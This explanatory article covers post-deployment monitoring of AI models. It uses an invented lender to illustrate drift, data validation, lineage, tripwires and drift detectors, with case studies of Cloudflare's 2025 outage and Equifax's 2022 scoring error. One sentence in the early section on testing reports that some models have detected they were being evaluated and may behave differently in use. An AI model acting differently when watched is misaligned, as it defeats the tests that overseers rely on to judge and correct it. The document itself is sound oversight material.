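# Runtime monitoring, tripwires and staged rollout controls for deployed AI models

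## What can go wrong after a model is deployed, and what controls exist?

Runtime monitoring measures the behavior of a live AI model, one that has been released and whose outputs people or other software act on. Operators usually combine it with two other controls, tripwires and staged rollouts. A tripwire is a preset limit on a monitored quantity, with a specified response if the quantity crosses it. A staged rollout gives a new version of a model to a small share of users first, which limits the damage a bad version can do before the operator withdraws it.

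Software teams were monitoring their products well before machine learning became common in them. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) trace this practice to DevOps, an approach to continuous testing and operation that the field was settling on by 2008, and to MLOps, its later offshoot for machine learning. Their report for NIST, the US standards institute, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. They found broad agreement that AI systems need monitoring after release, but the methods for doing it are far less settled.

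The example from here on is an invented lender. Its model uses an applicant's income, existing debts, credit score and payment history to estimate the probability that they will default (fail to repay). The lender declines applicants above a cut-off probability and prices the other loans by risk. The model scores 10,000 applications a day. This is a realistic load, since the American lending platform Upstart (2025) reported more than 2 million applications for the third quarter of 2025, or roughly 22,000 a day.

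### Why a tested model can fail without a software error

Ordinary software tends to fail visibly, as when a server stops answering or a program returns an error code and someone is alerted. A wrong prediction doesn't trigger an alert like this. If an applicant's true risk is 12% and the model returns 7%, the 7% arrives on time and in the right format, and the logs look the same as they would for a correct answer. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) call these silent failures in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and industry sources.

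Tests before release cannot rule out failures after deployment. A test measures a model on data already collected, under conditions the tester controls, and the result holds only while live data resembles the test data. Rao and colleagues add that many AI systems can give different outputs for the same input, so a test covers only a sample of their behaviour. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use.

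Upstart's third quarter shows how hard it can be to agree on whether something went wrong. The share of applications that became loans fell from 23.9% to 20.6%, and the company lent about $2.9 billion when analysts had expected $3.3 billion. American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) reports that the chief technology officer said the model had tightened credit in response to signs of economic stress, and that the chief executive conceded it was "overreacting". Yet Upstart's earnings release (2025) described the platform as "performing exactly as designed". Both descriptions can be true because the model did what it was built to do, with no software fault reported, but still produced fewer loans than the company wanted.

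### The model and the system around it

A model is a function learned from data. Most opportunities for failure are in the system around it, which includes everything that supplies the model's inputs, runs it and uses its outputs. Naveed and colleagues divide that system into five layers.

The preprocessing layer turns raw data into the inputs a model expects. An error there might begin when a partner website starts sending a lender annual income in a field meant for monthly income, which makes its applicants' incomes appear twelve times as high as they are. The inference layer, which includes the model itself, turns the prepared inputs into outputs. A typical failure there is that the model keeps predicting a 4% default rate for a group of borrowers who now default at 7%.

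The agentic layer exists only where a language model plans several steps and uses tools such as search or a database. If the lender had an assistant that collects missing documents, it might open another customer's records before returning the correct file, and a check on the final answer alone would miss that. The lowest layer is the serving infrastructure, which consists of computers, storage and networks. An overloaded server can drop loan applications at the busiest hour.

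In the application and business layer, people and other programs use the output. Here the lender's staff might use a score built for loans of up to $10,000 to approve loans of $50,000. The decisions would be bad even though every score was as accurate as before.

A fault in one layer can also show up in another. The income error begins in preprocessing, but the lender may first notice it as a rise in approvals, two layers away. This is a good reason to monitor more than the model, although none of the sources in the review covers all five layers.

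### Drift, and the error that resembles it

Drift is a change, after training, in the inputs a model receives or in how those inputs relate to outcomes. Write $X$ for an applicant's recorded details and $Y$ for the outcome, default or repayment. As *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sets out, the joint distribution of the two factors in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

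Each type of drift is a change in one of these factors. The table also includes data corruption, which is not drift, because it produces similar symptoms.

| Change | What moves | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs (covariate shift) | $P(X)$ moves, $P(Y \mid X)$ stays | An advertising campaign brings in students with short credit histories |
| Changed input-outcome relation (concept drift) | $P(Y \mid X)$ moves | Applicants with a score of 680 used to default 4% of the time and now default 7% of the time |
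| Changed outcome frequency (label shift) | $P(Y)$ moves, $P(X \mid Y)$ stays | Defaults double, but defaulters and repayers each look as they did before |
| Data corruption | The recorded $X$ moves, the applicants do not | A coding error at a credit bureau lowers people's scores |

If the students repay as other people with the same details do, the model's predictions can stay accurate even though its inputs have changed. However, a model is usually least accurate for the kinds of applicant that were rare in its training data. In practice, a change in inputs often comes with a change in how they relate to outcomes. In 2025 the average FICO score, a widely used American credit score, fell slightly, partly because reporting of overdue student loans had resumed, according to Auto Remarketing's *With additional insight about affordability, FICO watches average credit scores tick lower*. This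 changed the inputs to any model that uses these scores. It may also have changed how the scores relate to default, because they again reflect overdue student loans.

The clearest lending example of a changed relation comes from the pandemic. Paused loan payments, government support and lower spending pushed American credit scores up in 2020 and 2021. *The Role of Credit Scores*, an essay from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, followed people whose scores had risen from below 600 to above it. Before the pandemic, this group fell behind on credit cards in much the same pattern as everyone else. Afterwards the gap between this group and everyone else widened and stayed wide, which the essay treats as suggestive evidence that a score earned in those years meant less. According to Deer Park Tribune's *Pandemic boost to consumer credit is quickly turning sour for some borrowers*, the credit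 bureau TransUnion found that some of these borrowers missed payments like people who had scored 25 points lower before the pandemic. A change in the mix of borrowers does not seem to explain all of this, since the Philadelphia Fed's *Is household financial health improving* adjusted for the mix and still found the likelihood of delinquency rising above its pre-pandemic level.

TransUnion also maintained that scores still ranked borrowers very well. This can be true even if the probabilities attached to the scores are all too low, but lenders need accurate probabilities to set interest rates.

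Changed outcome frequency has a property that the other types lack: one correction repairs every prediction. If the overall default rate moves from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ while defaulters and repayers each keep their usual profile, Bayes' rule turns an old prediction $p$ into a new one $p'$:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose the default rate rises from 4% to 8%. The last factor is then about 2.09, and an applicant to whom the model assigns a 10% risk has an actual risk of about 19%. $P(Y \mid X)$ has therefore changed too, so the types of shift overlap. *Drift Happens* (2026) counts any change in $P(Y)$ as label shift, even if $P(X \mid Y)$ also changes. The stricter definition, which requires $P(X \mid Y)$ to stay the same, is more useful here because the single correction fails without that condition.

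Any of the three types could raise the default rate. The Federal Reserve (2025) reported that recent car loans were going unpaid more often than pre-pandemic ones, but that increase alone is not enough to identify the type. One way to tell the types apart is to compare the inputs separately within each outcome group, a method that *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes for hospitals. If defaulters look like earlier defaulters and repayers look like earlier repayers, only the frequency of default has changed.

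### Why a model should not adapt to corrupted data

On March 17, 2022, the credit bureau Equifax changed the code on a server that calculated credit scores. The new code calculated certain date-dependent inputs, such as whether someone had ever been 60 days late on a credit card, from a fixed date instead of the current one. The error lasted until April 8. It gave over 600,000 people scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low, according to a consent order from the CFPB (2025), the US consumer-finance regulator. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Equifax Pays Penalty to Resolve Allegations that it Provided Inaccurate Consumer Reports* records that lenders and insurers priced some loans and policies too high as a result. Equifax (2022) said the error did not affect the information in people's credit reports.

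Suppose the invented lender is in that position, and an error in the bureau's code gives applicants who should score 680 a score of 655. The lender charges them too much or refuses them. It then retrains its model on applications from those weeks. The people marked 655 in that data repay like people with 680, so the new model treats 655 as a safe score. Once the bureau repairs its code, the lender gives applicants who really do have 655 loans on terms meant for lower-risk borrowers. If the lender had not retrained its model, the repair would have ended the problem.

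*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point formally. Corruption changes the recorded inputs but not the true pattern behind them, so a model that adapts to it learns a mistake. The paper also notes that a detector that monitors only the error rate may be unable to distinguish corruption from a real change in that pattern.

### Label delay

Most of these distinctions depend on knowing outcomes, and outcomes come late. A label is the recorded outcome for one prediction, and label delay is the time between the prediction and the label's arrival. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) gives each prediction $i$ an arrival time $o_i$ for its label, which may be infinite if the label never comes. The evidence available at time $t$ is then

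$$S_t = \{(x_i, y_i) : i \le t,\ o_i \le t\}$$

that is, only the cases whose outcome is already in. Much research on drift assumes that labels arrive together with inputs, an assumption that *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) calls "rarely satisfied" in live systems.

The lender waits a long time to learn whether the model's predictions were right. Suppose the first payment is due 30 days after the loan, and a loan counts as defaulted when a payment is 90 days late. The first default among today's borrowers can then appear on day 120 at the earliest, by which time the model has scored another 1.2 million applications. The early labels are also skewed toward defaults, because the lender can record a default as soon as it happens but labels a loan good only when it stops waiting, perhaps after a year. Default rates can therefore be compared only between loans of the same age, which is why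 the Federal Reserve plots its car-loan figures by quarter of origination. The lender never gets labels for the applicants it rejects.

Sadeghian and colleagues handle delayed labels by monitoring on two schedules. Metrics that need labels, such as accuracy, lag by the length of the delay, while checks that need only inputs run immediately and can reveal a broken data feed the same day. Proxy outcomes are available sooner than the true ones. Hospitals sometimes use readmission within 30 days in place of a 90-day result, and a lender can count missed first payments. However, the relationship between a proxy and the true outcome can drift.

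### Where language models differ

Suppose the lender also uses a language model to write letters explaining refusals. Many different letters could be correct for the same applicant, and a fluent, courteous one could still give the wrong reason. The lender can check a prediction about a loan by seeing whether the borrower defaults, but no later event shows whether a letter was correct. Rao and colleagues report that without high-quality reference answers, evaluators often cannot reliably judge whether an output is correct.

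Operators fall back on human reviewers or on a second language model acting as judge. A model judge is cheaper and now common, but its verdicts are also model outputs, so someone has to check a sample of them. When the deployed model acts as an agent, operators need to record its intermediate steps as well as its answer.

### The control loop

All the controls fit into a loop of four steps: measure something, compare it with what it should be, decide what the difference means, and act. Naveed and colleagues divide the same sequence more finely into define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. At the lender, for example, monitoring might show that 9% of today's applications have no recorded income, compared with the usual 2%. An analyst finds a broken field on the web form, and the lender sends the affected applications to staff until the field is fixed.

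Several controls provide measurements. Data checks examine inputs as they arrive, and performance monitoring compares predictions with actual outcomes once those are known. Fairness monitoring makes such measurements separately for different groups of people. Feature attribution measures how much one input contributed to one output, which helps locate a problem. Data lineage is a record of where data came from, how it was changed and which model version used it. It lets a lender, for example, find every decision that used data from a bad feed. A shadow run measures how a new model performs on live inputs without using its outputs.

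A canary release sends a small share of live traffic to a new model and compares its results with the old model's before sending the rest. A tripwire sets the limit for that comparison and specifies the response if the limit is crossed.

Deciding means choosing whether to wait, investigate, retrain or reverse. The Equifax case shows why that choice should not be automatic. Change control sets the rules for recording, testing, approving and reversing any resulting change.

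Retraining fits the model to newer data, and rollback restores an earlier version. Throttling limits the rate, amount or type of actions a live model may take. When the lender restricts the model, an older model, fixed rules or a person takes over as the fallback.

Two further controls govern the loop. Validation critically reviews whether a model works as intended and where its limits lie. Model risk management is an organisation's process for listing, validating, monitoring and governing all its models.

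The monitoring loop can run only as fast as its measurements arrive. The lender must wait at least 120 days to see the first default among today's borrowers, but it can compare today's applications with last month's on the same day.

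## How do teams check the data a live model receives?

Automatic checks can look for missing, outdated or implausible inputs on the day an application arrives. If a fault gets past these checks, the lender needs data lineage to work out which decisions it affected.

### Tracing one loan decision

Suppose the lender declines an applicant on June 3 and she complains. The model estimated her risk of default at 13%, and the lender declines anyone above 12%. An analyst uses the lineage record to trace the decision back to the data.

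| Link in the record | Entry for this applicant | Use to the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Decision threshold | Decline above 12%, in force since April 1 | Confirms that the lender applied the right rule |
| Model version | Model 12 | Allows an exact rerun |
| Feature version | Debt-to-income ratio, version 7, value 36% | Gives the number the model received |
| Transformation code | Code deployed on June 1 | Explains how raw data became 36% |
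| Snapshot | Her data as it stood at 9:14 a.m. on June 3 | Allows a recalculation from the same starting point |
| Source | Credit bureau file and web form | Tells the analyst where to check the original |

A feature is an input in the form the model uses. In this case, it is the share of monthly income that goes on debt payments. According to the snapshot, the applicant earns $4,000 a month and pays $1,000 towards debts, so the share is 25%. But the model received 36%. The analyst reads the code for version 7 and finds that it counts the applicant's $450 student-loan payment twice. With version 6, the same snapshot gives a ratio of 25% and a predicted risk of 9%, so the lender should have approved her.

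The analyst can now start from the faulty code and find everyone it affected. Version 7 was live for three days and processed about 30,000 applications, of which 6,000 listed a student loan. Rescoring those 6,000 with version 6 shows which applicants the lender wrongly refused or overcharged.

Without the record, the lender would probably blame the model and go back to model 11. That would not help, because model 11 would receive the same inflated ratio until the lender restored version 6 of the feature. Without the snapshots, the lender would also struggle to rescore anyone, because credit files change every month and a copy fetched in August could not be used to check a decision made in June.

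Large banks had a version of this problem before machine learning was common. In the 2008 financial crisis, many could not quickly add up how much they stood to lose if a particular firm failed. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, responded in 2013 with 14 principles, usually called BCBS 239. Under these principles, the largest banks should produce risk figures that are accurate, complete and timely, and reconcile them with their sources. A bank can hardly do that without knowing which systems and calculations produced a figure, so the principles gave banks a strong reason to build lineage records. In the Committee's 2023 review, only two of 31 banks complied fully. The principles concern risk reports for the whole bank, so a bank could satisfy them and still be unable to trace the data behind one refused loan.

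### Checking data as it arrives

TensorFlow Data Validation (TFDV) is an early and well-documented tool for these checks. Google built it for its own products and released it as open-source software in 2018 (Mewald and Polyzotis, *Introducing TensorFlow Data Validation*, 2018). According to *Data validation for machine learning* (2019), hundreds of Google's product teams were using the underlying system to check several petabytes of data a day.

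TFDV calculates statistics on past data and uses them to draft a schema, a description of what each input should look like. The schema's contents include data types, ranges, categories and whether an input is present (*The Pipeline for the Continuous Development of Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2023). Developers can correct the draft. TFDV then compares each new batch of data with the schema and alerts someone to any mismatch.

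That person has to decide whether the data or the schema is wrong, as *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (2021) explains. If the lender adds "gig worker" to the job types on its form, the new value is correct and the schema is out of date. If the text "4,000 USD" appears in a numeric field, someone should fix the data.

Range checks are easy to write but can be too loose. A limit of $50,000 on monthly income would catch an annual salary of $60,000 entered in the monthly field but miss one of $48,000. The lender can catch more of these errors by also comparing the median income from each partner website with its usual value.

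For missing values, the lender needs to know how much variation is normal. If a share $p$ of $n$ applications usually lacks an income, a simple upper limit is

$$p + 3\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 2\%$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the limit is about 2.4%. This limit allows only for chance variation between applicants. The daily figure also varies for ordinary reasons, such as more people applying by phone at weekends, so a limit based on the spread of past daily figures will raise fewer false alarms.

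A freshness check subtracts the time stamp on the data from the current time. Suppose the bureau sends a new file every 24 hours and the transfer fails on Monday night. On Tuesday the lender scores applicants with Monday's file. Every value in it has the right type and a plausible size, so only the file's age reveals the fault.

A frozen-value check detects an input that has stopped changing. The tolerance has to differ between inputs because some normally repeat the same value. The number of bankruptcies may be zero for 200 applicants in a row, while 200 identical incomes almost certainly mean a broken feed. Teams can record the longest unchanged run in clean data for each input and alert only when a new run is several times longer.

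The remaining check compares training data with live data. For an input with categories, TFDV can measure the largest gap between any category's share of the training data, $p_i$, and its share of the live data, $q_i$:

$$d = \max_i |p_i - q_i|$$

If retired people were 15% of the training data and are 27% of today's applicants, and no other group's share has changed by more, $d$ is 0.12. The cause may be genuine drift, or it may be training-serving skew, an error in which the lender prepares the same data differently for training and for live use. For instance, the training code might replace a missing income with the median while the live code replaces it with zero. With the usual 2% of incomes missing, the model would then treat 200 applicants a day as having no income. To tell drift from skew, the lender can run a sample of live applications through the training code. If the training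 and live code are consistent, they should produce the same features for the same person.

### Why the average can miss scrambled data

If an error shuffles the values in a column, the mean, variance, minimum, maximum and number of missing entries all stay the same, because none of them depends on the order of the values.

Take a borrower's card balance over six months:

- In the right order it is $4,000, $4,100, $4,200, $4,300, $4,400, $4,500.
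- After an error scrambles the months it is $4,200, $4,500, $4,000, $4,400, $4,100, $4,300.

The mean is $4,250 in both cases. However, a steady rise in debt has become an erratic series, and a model that uses the trend will misread it. The average size of the step from one value to the next reveals the error:

$$D = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=1}^{n-1} |x_{t+1} - x_t|$$

$D$ is $100 for the correct series and $340 for the scrambled one. Sadeghian and colleagues apply this check to successive rows of a data stream by comparing $D$ with its value in clean data.

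The check depends on neighbouring values resembling each other. Loan applicants arrive in no particular order, so neighbouring incomes are mostly unrelated. If a faulty join gives each applicant the next applicant's income, the mean, the variance and $D$ all stay about the same. To detect this error, the lender would have to check relationships between columns. Income and the amount requested normally rise together, and the faulty join would almost eliminate that correlation.

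### Too many alerts, and the tools in use now

Adding checks also adds false alarms, and staff may soon stop reading alarms if false ones are frequent. Suppose a model has 100 inputs and the check on each has a 1% chance of a false alarm on a normal day. If the checks are independent, at least one false alarm goes off on $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, of normal days.

Meta's data checks missed some faults and raised false alarms. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023), which describes the company's attempt to automate its checks, found that most machine-learning pipelines had some schema validation but still suffered many data corruptions. Most other methods raised alerts for abnormalities that the team expected. The lender's equivalent would be an alert every January, when people apply for loans to pay off their holiday spending.

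Meta summarised each partition of the data, such as one day's records, and judged the summary as a whole. In its published version, *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports that precision, the share of alerts that point to real faults, was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier method. If one alert in five was real under the earlier method, about two in five would be real under Meta's. This is a large gain for the people reading the alerts, but it comes from a case study at a single company.

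TFDV remains in use, and Naveed and colleagues cited it in 2026 as an example of mature support for checking data at scale. It runs as one step of TFX, Google's toolkit for machine-learning pipelines, which was still getting updates in 2026. TensorFlow's *TFX 1.21.0 Release* added a backup method for searching lineage records when a software component is missing. Teams that don't use TFX can write similar rules in other open-source libraries, such as Great Expectations or Amazon's Deequ.

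### Cloudflare's oversized feature file

On November 18, 2025, a bad input file for a machine-learning model caused many websites to start showing error pages. The sites relied on Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects internet traffic for others. Its model scores how likely each request is to come from a bot, and customers can use the score to block bots. The model reads a list of its features from a file that Cloudflare regenerates every five minutes and sends to its entire network.

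Cloudflare (2025) traced the fault to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The query that built the file listed columns without specifying a database, so after the change it also returned duplicate columns from a second database. The model normally used about 60 features and the software allowed at most 200, but the resulting file had more than 200. Cloudflare also says the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 features would give only 120.

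The newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software crashed when it reached the limit, and visitors saw errors. The older version kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots risked blocking real people, with no error message to explain why.

The diagnosis took about two hours. Cloudflare was updating its database gradually, so each new file could be good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it. The network kept recovering and failing again, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on separate infrastructure, also went down by coincidence. An automated test detected a problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first customer errors in the company's timeline, but engineers were not confident that the file was the cause until 13:37. They sent out an earlier version of the file. Most traffic was flowing again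 by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

A schema check run before the file went out would have caught this. It only had to require that each feature appear once, or that the total stay near 60. If the file failed, the sensible response would have been to keep the previous one, though bot detection would have been slightly outdated. Cloudflare limited the number of features to manage memory, but the software applied that limit on the live servers, where exceeding it caused a crash. The company has since said it will check files it generates as strictly as files from users.

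The older software needed a different check, a frozen-value check on the scores, which would have found that every request was getting the same zero. A lineage record showing which part of the database produced each file could also have shortened the search by linking the bad files to the parts that had just changed.

### Equifax's wrong date

Most of these checks would have missed the error Equifax made in spring 2022, when it used a fixed date instead of the current one. Suppose the fixed date was March 1. Someone who applied for three credit cards between March 5 and March 15 would appear to have made no recent applications. Zero is an ordinary value for that input and has the right type and range. According to *Equifax Facing Class Action After 'Glitch'*, Equifax said the inputs that might be wrong included the number of credit inquiries in one month and the age of a person's oldest account.

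Equifax began investigating on March 22, five days after the change, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024). It fixed the problem partly on April 6 and fully on April 8, but mentioned only the April 6 date in its statement that August. The CFPB later found that the company had put "test code" into a live scoring server.

A simple freshness check that compared the calculation date in the formula with the date on the server's clock would have exposed the error on the first day.

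A lender would have found the errors much harder to notice. Equifax told the housing agency Freddie Mac that about 12% of the scores it released in this period might be wrong, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Equifax issued wrong credit scores for millions of consumers*. Suppose those scores were 10 points too low on average. The overall mean would fall by 1.2 points. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 90 points, the daily mean of 10,000 applications varies by about 0.9 points by chance, so a limit of three standard deviations would not trigger. The shift would cross the limit only when averaged over six days, and by then a change in the mix of applicants could explain it equally well. Errors in both directions would make the shift even smaller.

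A lender that bought both Equifax's credit reports and its calculated inputs could have used a better check. Equifax says the error did not change the information in the reports, which include the dates of inquiries and accounts, so the lender could have recalculated a few inputs from the reports and found that they differed from the ones Equifax supplied.

To work out who was affected, Equifax did the same kind of rerun as in the student-loan example, comparing the scores it had issued with simulated scores from the corrected code. The *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) uses that comparison to define who can claim. Anyone qualifies if Equifax gave a third party a score or input about them that differed at all from the corrected one.

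The published totals vary because they cover different groups. About 4 million people are eligible for the settlement, according to AJC's *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (2026). The CFPB counted only people whose scores were too low, 600,000 of them by at least 10 points and 139,000 by at least 25. Equifax said in 2022 that fewer than 300,000 people had scores that shifted by 25 points or more, but did not say in which direction.

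Equifax agreed to a $100 million settlement while denying liability. A judge gave it preliminary approval on August 17, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Equifax agrees to $100 million settlement over credit score errors* (2026). If all 4 million people claimed, each would get $25 before legal fees and costs.

### Lineage for language models

The lender should keep a longer record for its letter-writing assistant, because more things can change its output. This record should include the model version, the exact prompt (with staff's standing instructions) and the settings that control randomness. If the assistant looks up company policies before writing, the lender should also record the passages it retrieved and the version of each document. If it uses tools, such as a program that fetches an applicant's payment history, the lender should record the tool's version, the request and the result.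 The request and result also show whether the assistant opened the wrong customer's file.

Suppose an applicant receives a letter stating that the lender requires two years in the same job, a rule the lender dropped in January. If the record contains last year's policy document, the search step supplied outdated material and the model repeated it. The lender should remove the document and find every other letter that drew on it. If the record contains the current policy, the model made up the requirement or failed to use the document, and removing documents won't help. Naveed and colleagues recommend measuring retrieval and generation separately for this reason.

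Reruns are less informative here than with the loan model, because a language model may write a different letter from the same prompt, and an outside supplier may update or retire the model. The lender therefore has to store the original letter with its inputs. These logs contain a lot of personal data, so the lender must also restrict who can read them and decide how long to keep them, subject to any legal retention requirements.

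### What lineage cannot show

Even a complete lineage record doesn't show whether the data is correct, so a decision it documents can still be wrong. If an applicant overstates her income, the lender can trace the false figure from the web form through every later step without learning that it is false. The record also leaves out work that people do outside the system, such as correcting a column in a spreadsheet before uploading it.

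Lineage identifies the decisions that used faulty data, but many of those decisions would have been the same with correct data. In the student-loan example, 6,000 applications had an inflated ratio, and the analyst had to rescore them to find the ones where the error changed the decision. Even after rescoring, the lender cannot tell how a refused applicant would have repaid.

An organisation's records usually cover only its own activity. Equifax could recalculate its scores, but it did not know what each lender had done with them, and it pointed out that a changed score does not always change a credit decision. It had to work with the lenders to find the actual harm. They had records of their own decisions but not of the code on Equifax's server. Equifax estimated that about 51,000 people seeking credit in Pennsylvania had received scores that were too low, but even this estimate left out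 an unknown number of "soft" inquiries, which are credit checks that do not appear on a person's report.

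## When should falling performance raise an alarm?

A model can lose accuracy even when its inputs are complete, fresh and correct, and data checks won't detect the loss. The lender therefore needs a tripwire on a measure more closely tied to performance. One candidate is the share of borrowers who miss their first payment, because the lender knows it 30 days after making the loans, about three months before the first default can appear. The lender has to settle six things before this tripwire can work.

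| Part | The lender's choice | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Share of first payments missed | Which failures the tripwire can reveal |
| Baseline | 2.0%, last year's average | What counts as normal |
| Window | One day, with about 3,000 payments due | Longer windows are steadier but slower |
| Limit | 2.8%, three standard deviations above the baseline | The balance between false alarms and missed faults |
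| Owner | The credit analyst on duty | Whether anyone acts |
| Response | Check the data feeds that day, and meanwhile send loans over $20,000 to staff | How much harm occurs during the investigation |

Naveed and colleagues point out that the same figures can look normal or alarming depending on the baseline. If missed payments creep up from 2.0% to 2.6% over a year, a limit based on the previous month may never trigger, while a limit based on the previous year's average will trigger about one day in four by the end of that year. They also found that software now does most of the observing and detecting, but people still do much of the configuring of monitors, investigating of alarms and responding. If an alarm has no owner, probably no one will act on it. If the owner finds that the model has got worse, there is a separate decision about whether to retrain it, watch it or roll it back.

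### Comparing today's applicants with a baseline

Even a first payment takes 30 days to come due, but the lender sees its applicants' details at once. Credit lenders most often compare these with a baseline using the population stability index (PSI), according to du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. The lender sorts applicants into $k$ groups. If group $j$ had share $q_j$ at baseline and has share $P_j$ now, then

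$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} (P_j - q_j)\,\ln\frac{P_j}{q_j}$$

Say that applicants with low, middling and high credit scores made up 20%, 50% and 30% of the baseline, and now make up 30%, 50% and 20%. The middle group contributes nothing, and each of the others contributes about 0.04:

$$(0.3-0.2)\ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.2} + 0 + (0.2-0.3)\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.3} \approx 0.08$$

By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change and one above 0.25 means a substantial change. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper limit at 0.2. A PSI of 0.08 would not raise an alarm under either rule. Yet if the three groups default at rates of 8%, 4% and 2%, the expected default rate has risen from 4.2% to 4.8%, which means about one-seventh more defaults. The PSI would also be 0.08 if the two sets of shares were swapped, which would mean that applicants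 had become safer by the same amount.

The rule of thumb also ignores sample size. When nothing has changed, chance produces an average PSI of about $(k-1)/m$ for $k$ groups and $m$ applicants. With ten groups and 100 applicants, that is 0.09, so a small branch could cross 0.1 on an ordinary day. With 10,000 applicants, the index exceeds 0.002 by chance only about one day in a hundred. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) derives standard errors for the PSI, so a lender can replace the rule of thumb with a statistical test. Very small groups still cause problems because they can dominate the sum, and the index becomes infinite if a group is empty in only one of the two samples.

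The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test avoids groups altogether if the input is a number. At every possible credit score, the lender works out what share of applicants fall at or below it, once for the baseline and once for today. The test statistic $D$ is the largest gap between the two shares. With only the three groups above, the running totals are 20%, 70% and 100% at baseline and 30%, 80% and 100% now, so $D$ is 0.1. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, describe a version for data streams that compares two windows of $n$ values and raises an alarm when

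$$D > \sqrt{\frac{-\ln \alpha}{n}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of a false alarm. For $\alpha = 1\%$ and $n = 10{,}000$ the limit is about 0.021, so this test would raise an alarm for the change that did not trigger the PSI rule.

The two disagree because the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures whether chance could explain a change, and in a large sample chance explains very little. du Pisanie and colleagues give an example with 100,000 customers in which the share of men moves from 50% to 50.5%. The test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so it rejects stability over a change that hardly any lender would care about. They propose a measure of effect size that does not depend on the sample size:

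$$\Gamma = \sum_{j=1}^{k} q_j\,\frac{|P_j - q_j|}{\sqrt{q_j(1-q_j)}}$$

They suggest acting when $\Gamma$ exceeds 0.1. It is 0.01 for the men and about 0.12 for the lender's credit scores, which seems more sensible than the results from either older method. However, they chose the 0.1 limit from simulated examples, so a lender should check it against its own history.

None of these measures distinguish a change in the applicants from a change in how they are measured. For example, if a new credit company checks everyone's file for marketing, every applicant gains an extra inquiry and looks riskier, though nobody's risk has changed.

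### Small changes that persist

A limit on single days will miss a small rise that lasts. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from the 1950s that adds up small excesses until the total is large enough to act on. If $x_t$ is the day's rate of missed payments, $\mu_0$ the baseline and $\delta$ a small excess that the lender tolerates, the running total is

$$g_t = \max(0,\ g_{t-1} + x_t - \mu_0 - \delta)$$

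and the alarm goes off when $g_t$ exceeds a limit $\lambda$. With $\mu_0 = 2.0$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, all in percentage points, six days might look like this:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments missed (%) | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Excess over 2.1 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Running total | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

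The alarm goes off on day 6, although no single day came near 2.8%. The total never falls below zero, so a good month cannot offset a later rise.

With these settings, the lender would get a false alarm roughly every four months and would notice a lasting rise to 2.3% in about five days. Raising $\lambda$ to 1.3 would be a good trade for most lenders, because false alarms would come more than a year apart and detection would take about seven days.

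The Page-Hinkley test is a variant for cases without a reliable baseline. It replaces $\mu_0$ with the average of all the data so far, and raises an alarm when the running sum climbs more than $\lambda$ above its lowest point. A slow rise also pulls up the average, which makes the rise harder to detect.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, also chooses its own window length. It works on a list of recent results, such as whether each prediction was wrong:

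1. Add the newest result to the window.
2. Split the window into an older and a newer part, in many different places, and compare the two averages each time.
3. If the averages at some split differ by more than a limit $\epsilon$, report a change and discard the older part.
4. Otherwise keep everything and let the window grow.

The limit is

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4|W|}{\delta}}$$

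where $|W|$ is the length of the window, $m$ is the harmonic mean of the lengths of the two parts and $\delta$ is now a confidence setting. With 1,000 results in each part and $\delta = 0.01$, the averages have to differ by more than 8 percentage points. A rise in defaults from 4% to 7% would go unnoticed until the window had grown much longer.

It is hard to say which detector is best. Khan and Sadaoui tested 15 methods on six artificial data streams and two real ones. Of the five that work like factory control charts, the one that did best on sudden artificial drift did worst on the real data. They also scored each method by how well the model performed when it was retrained after every alarm, which can favor an oversensitive detector. In a similar set-up, *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) found that higher accuracy tended to go with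 more false alarms, probably because benchmarks don't penalize extra retraining. At the lender, by contrast, every retrained model needs validation before it can go live.

### The cost of looking often

Suppose the lender tests 50 metrics every day, and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm. Even if nothing goes wrong all year, it should expect

$$50 \times 365 \times 0.01 \approx 180$$

false alarms. If six real faults also occur and each triggers one alarm, only about 3% of alarms are real.

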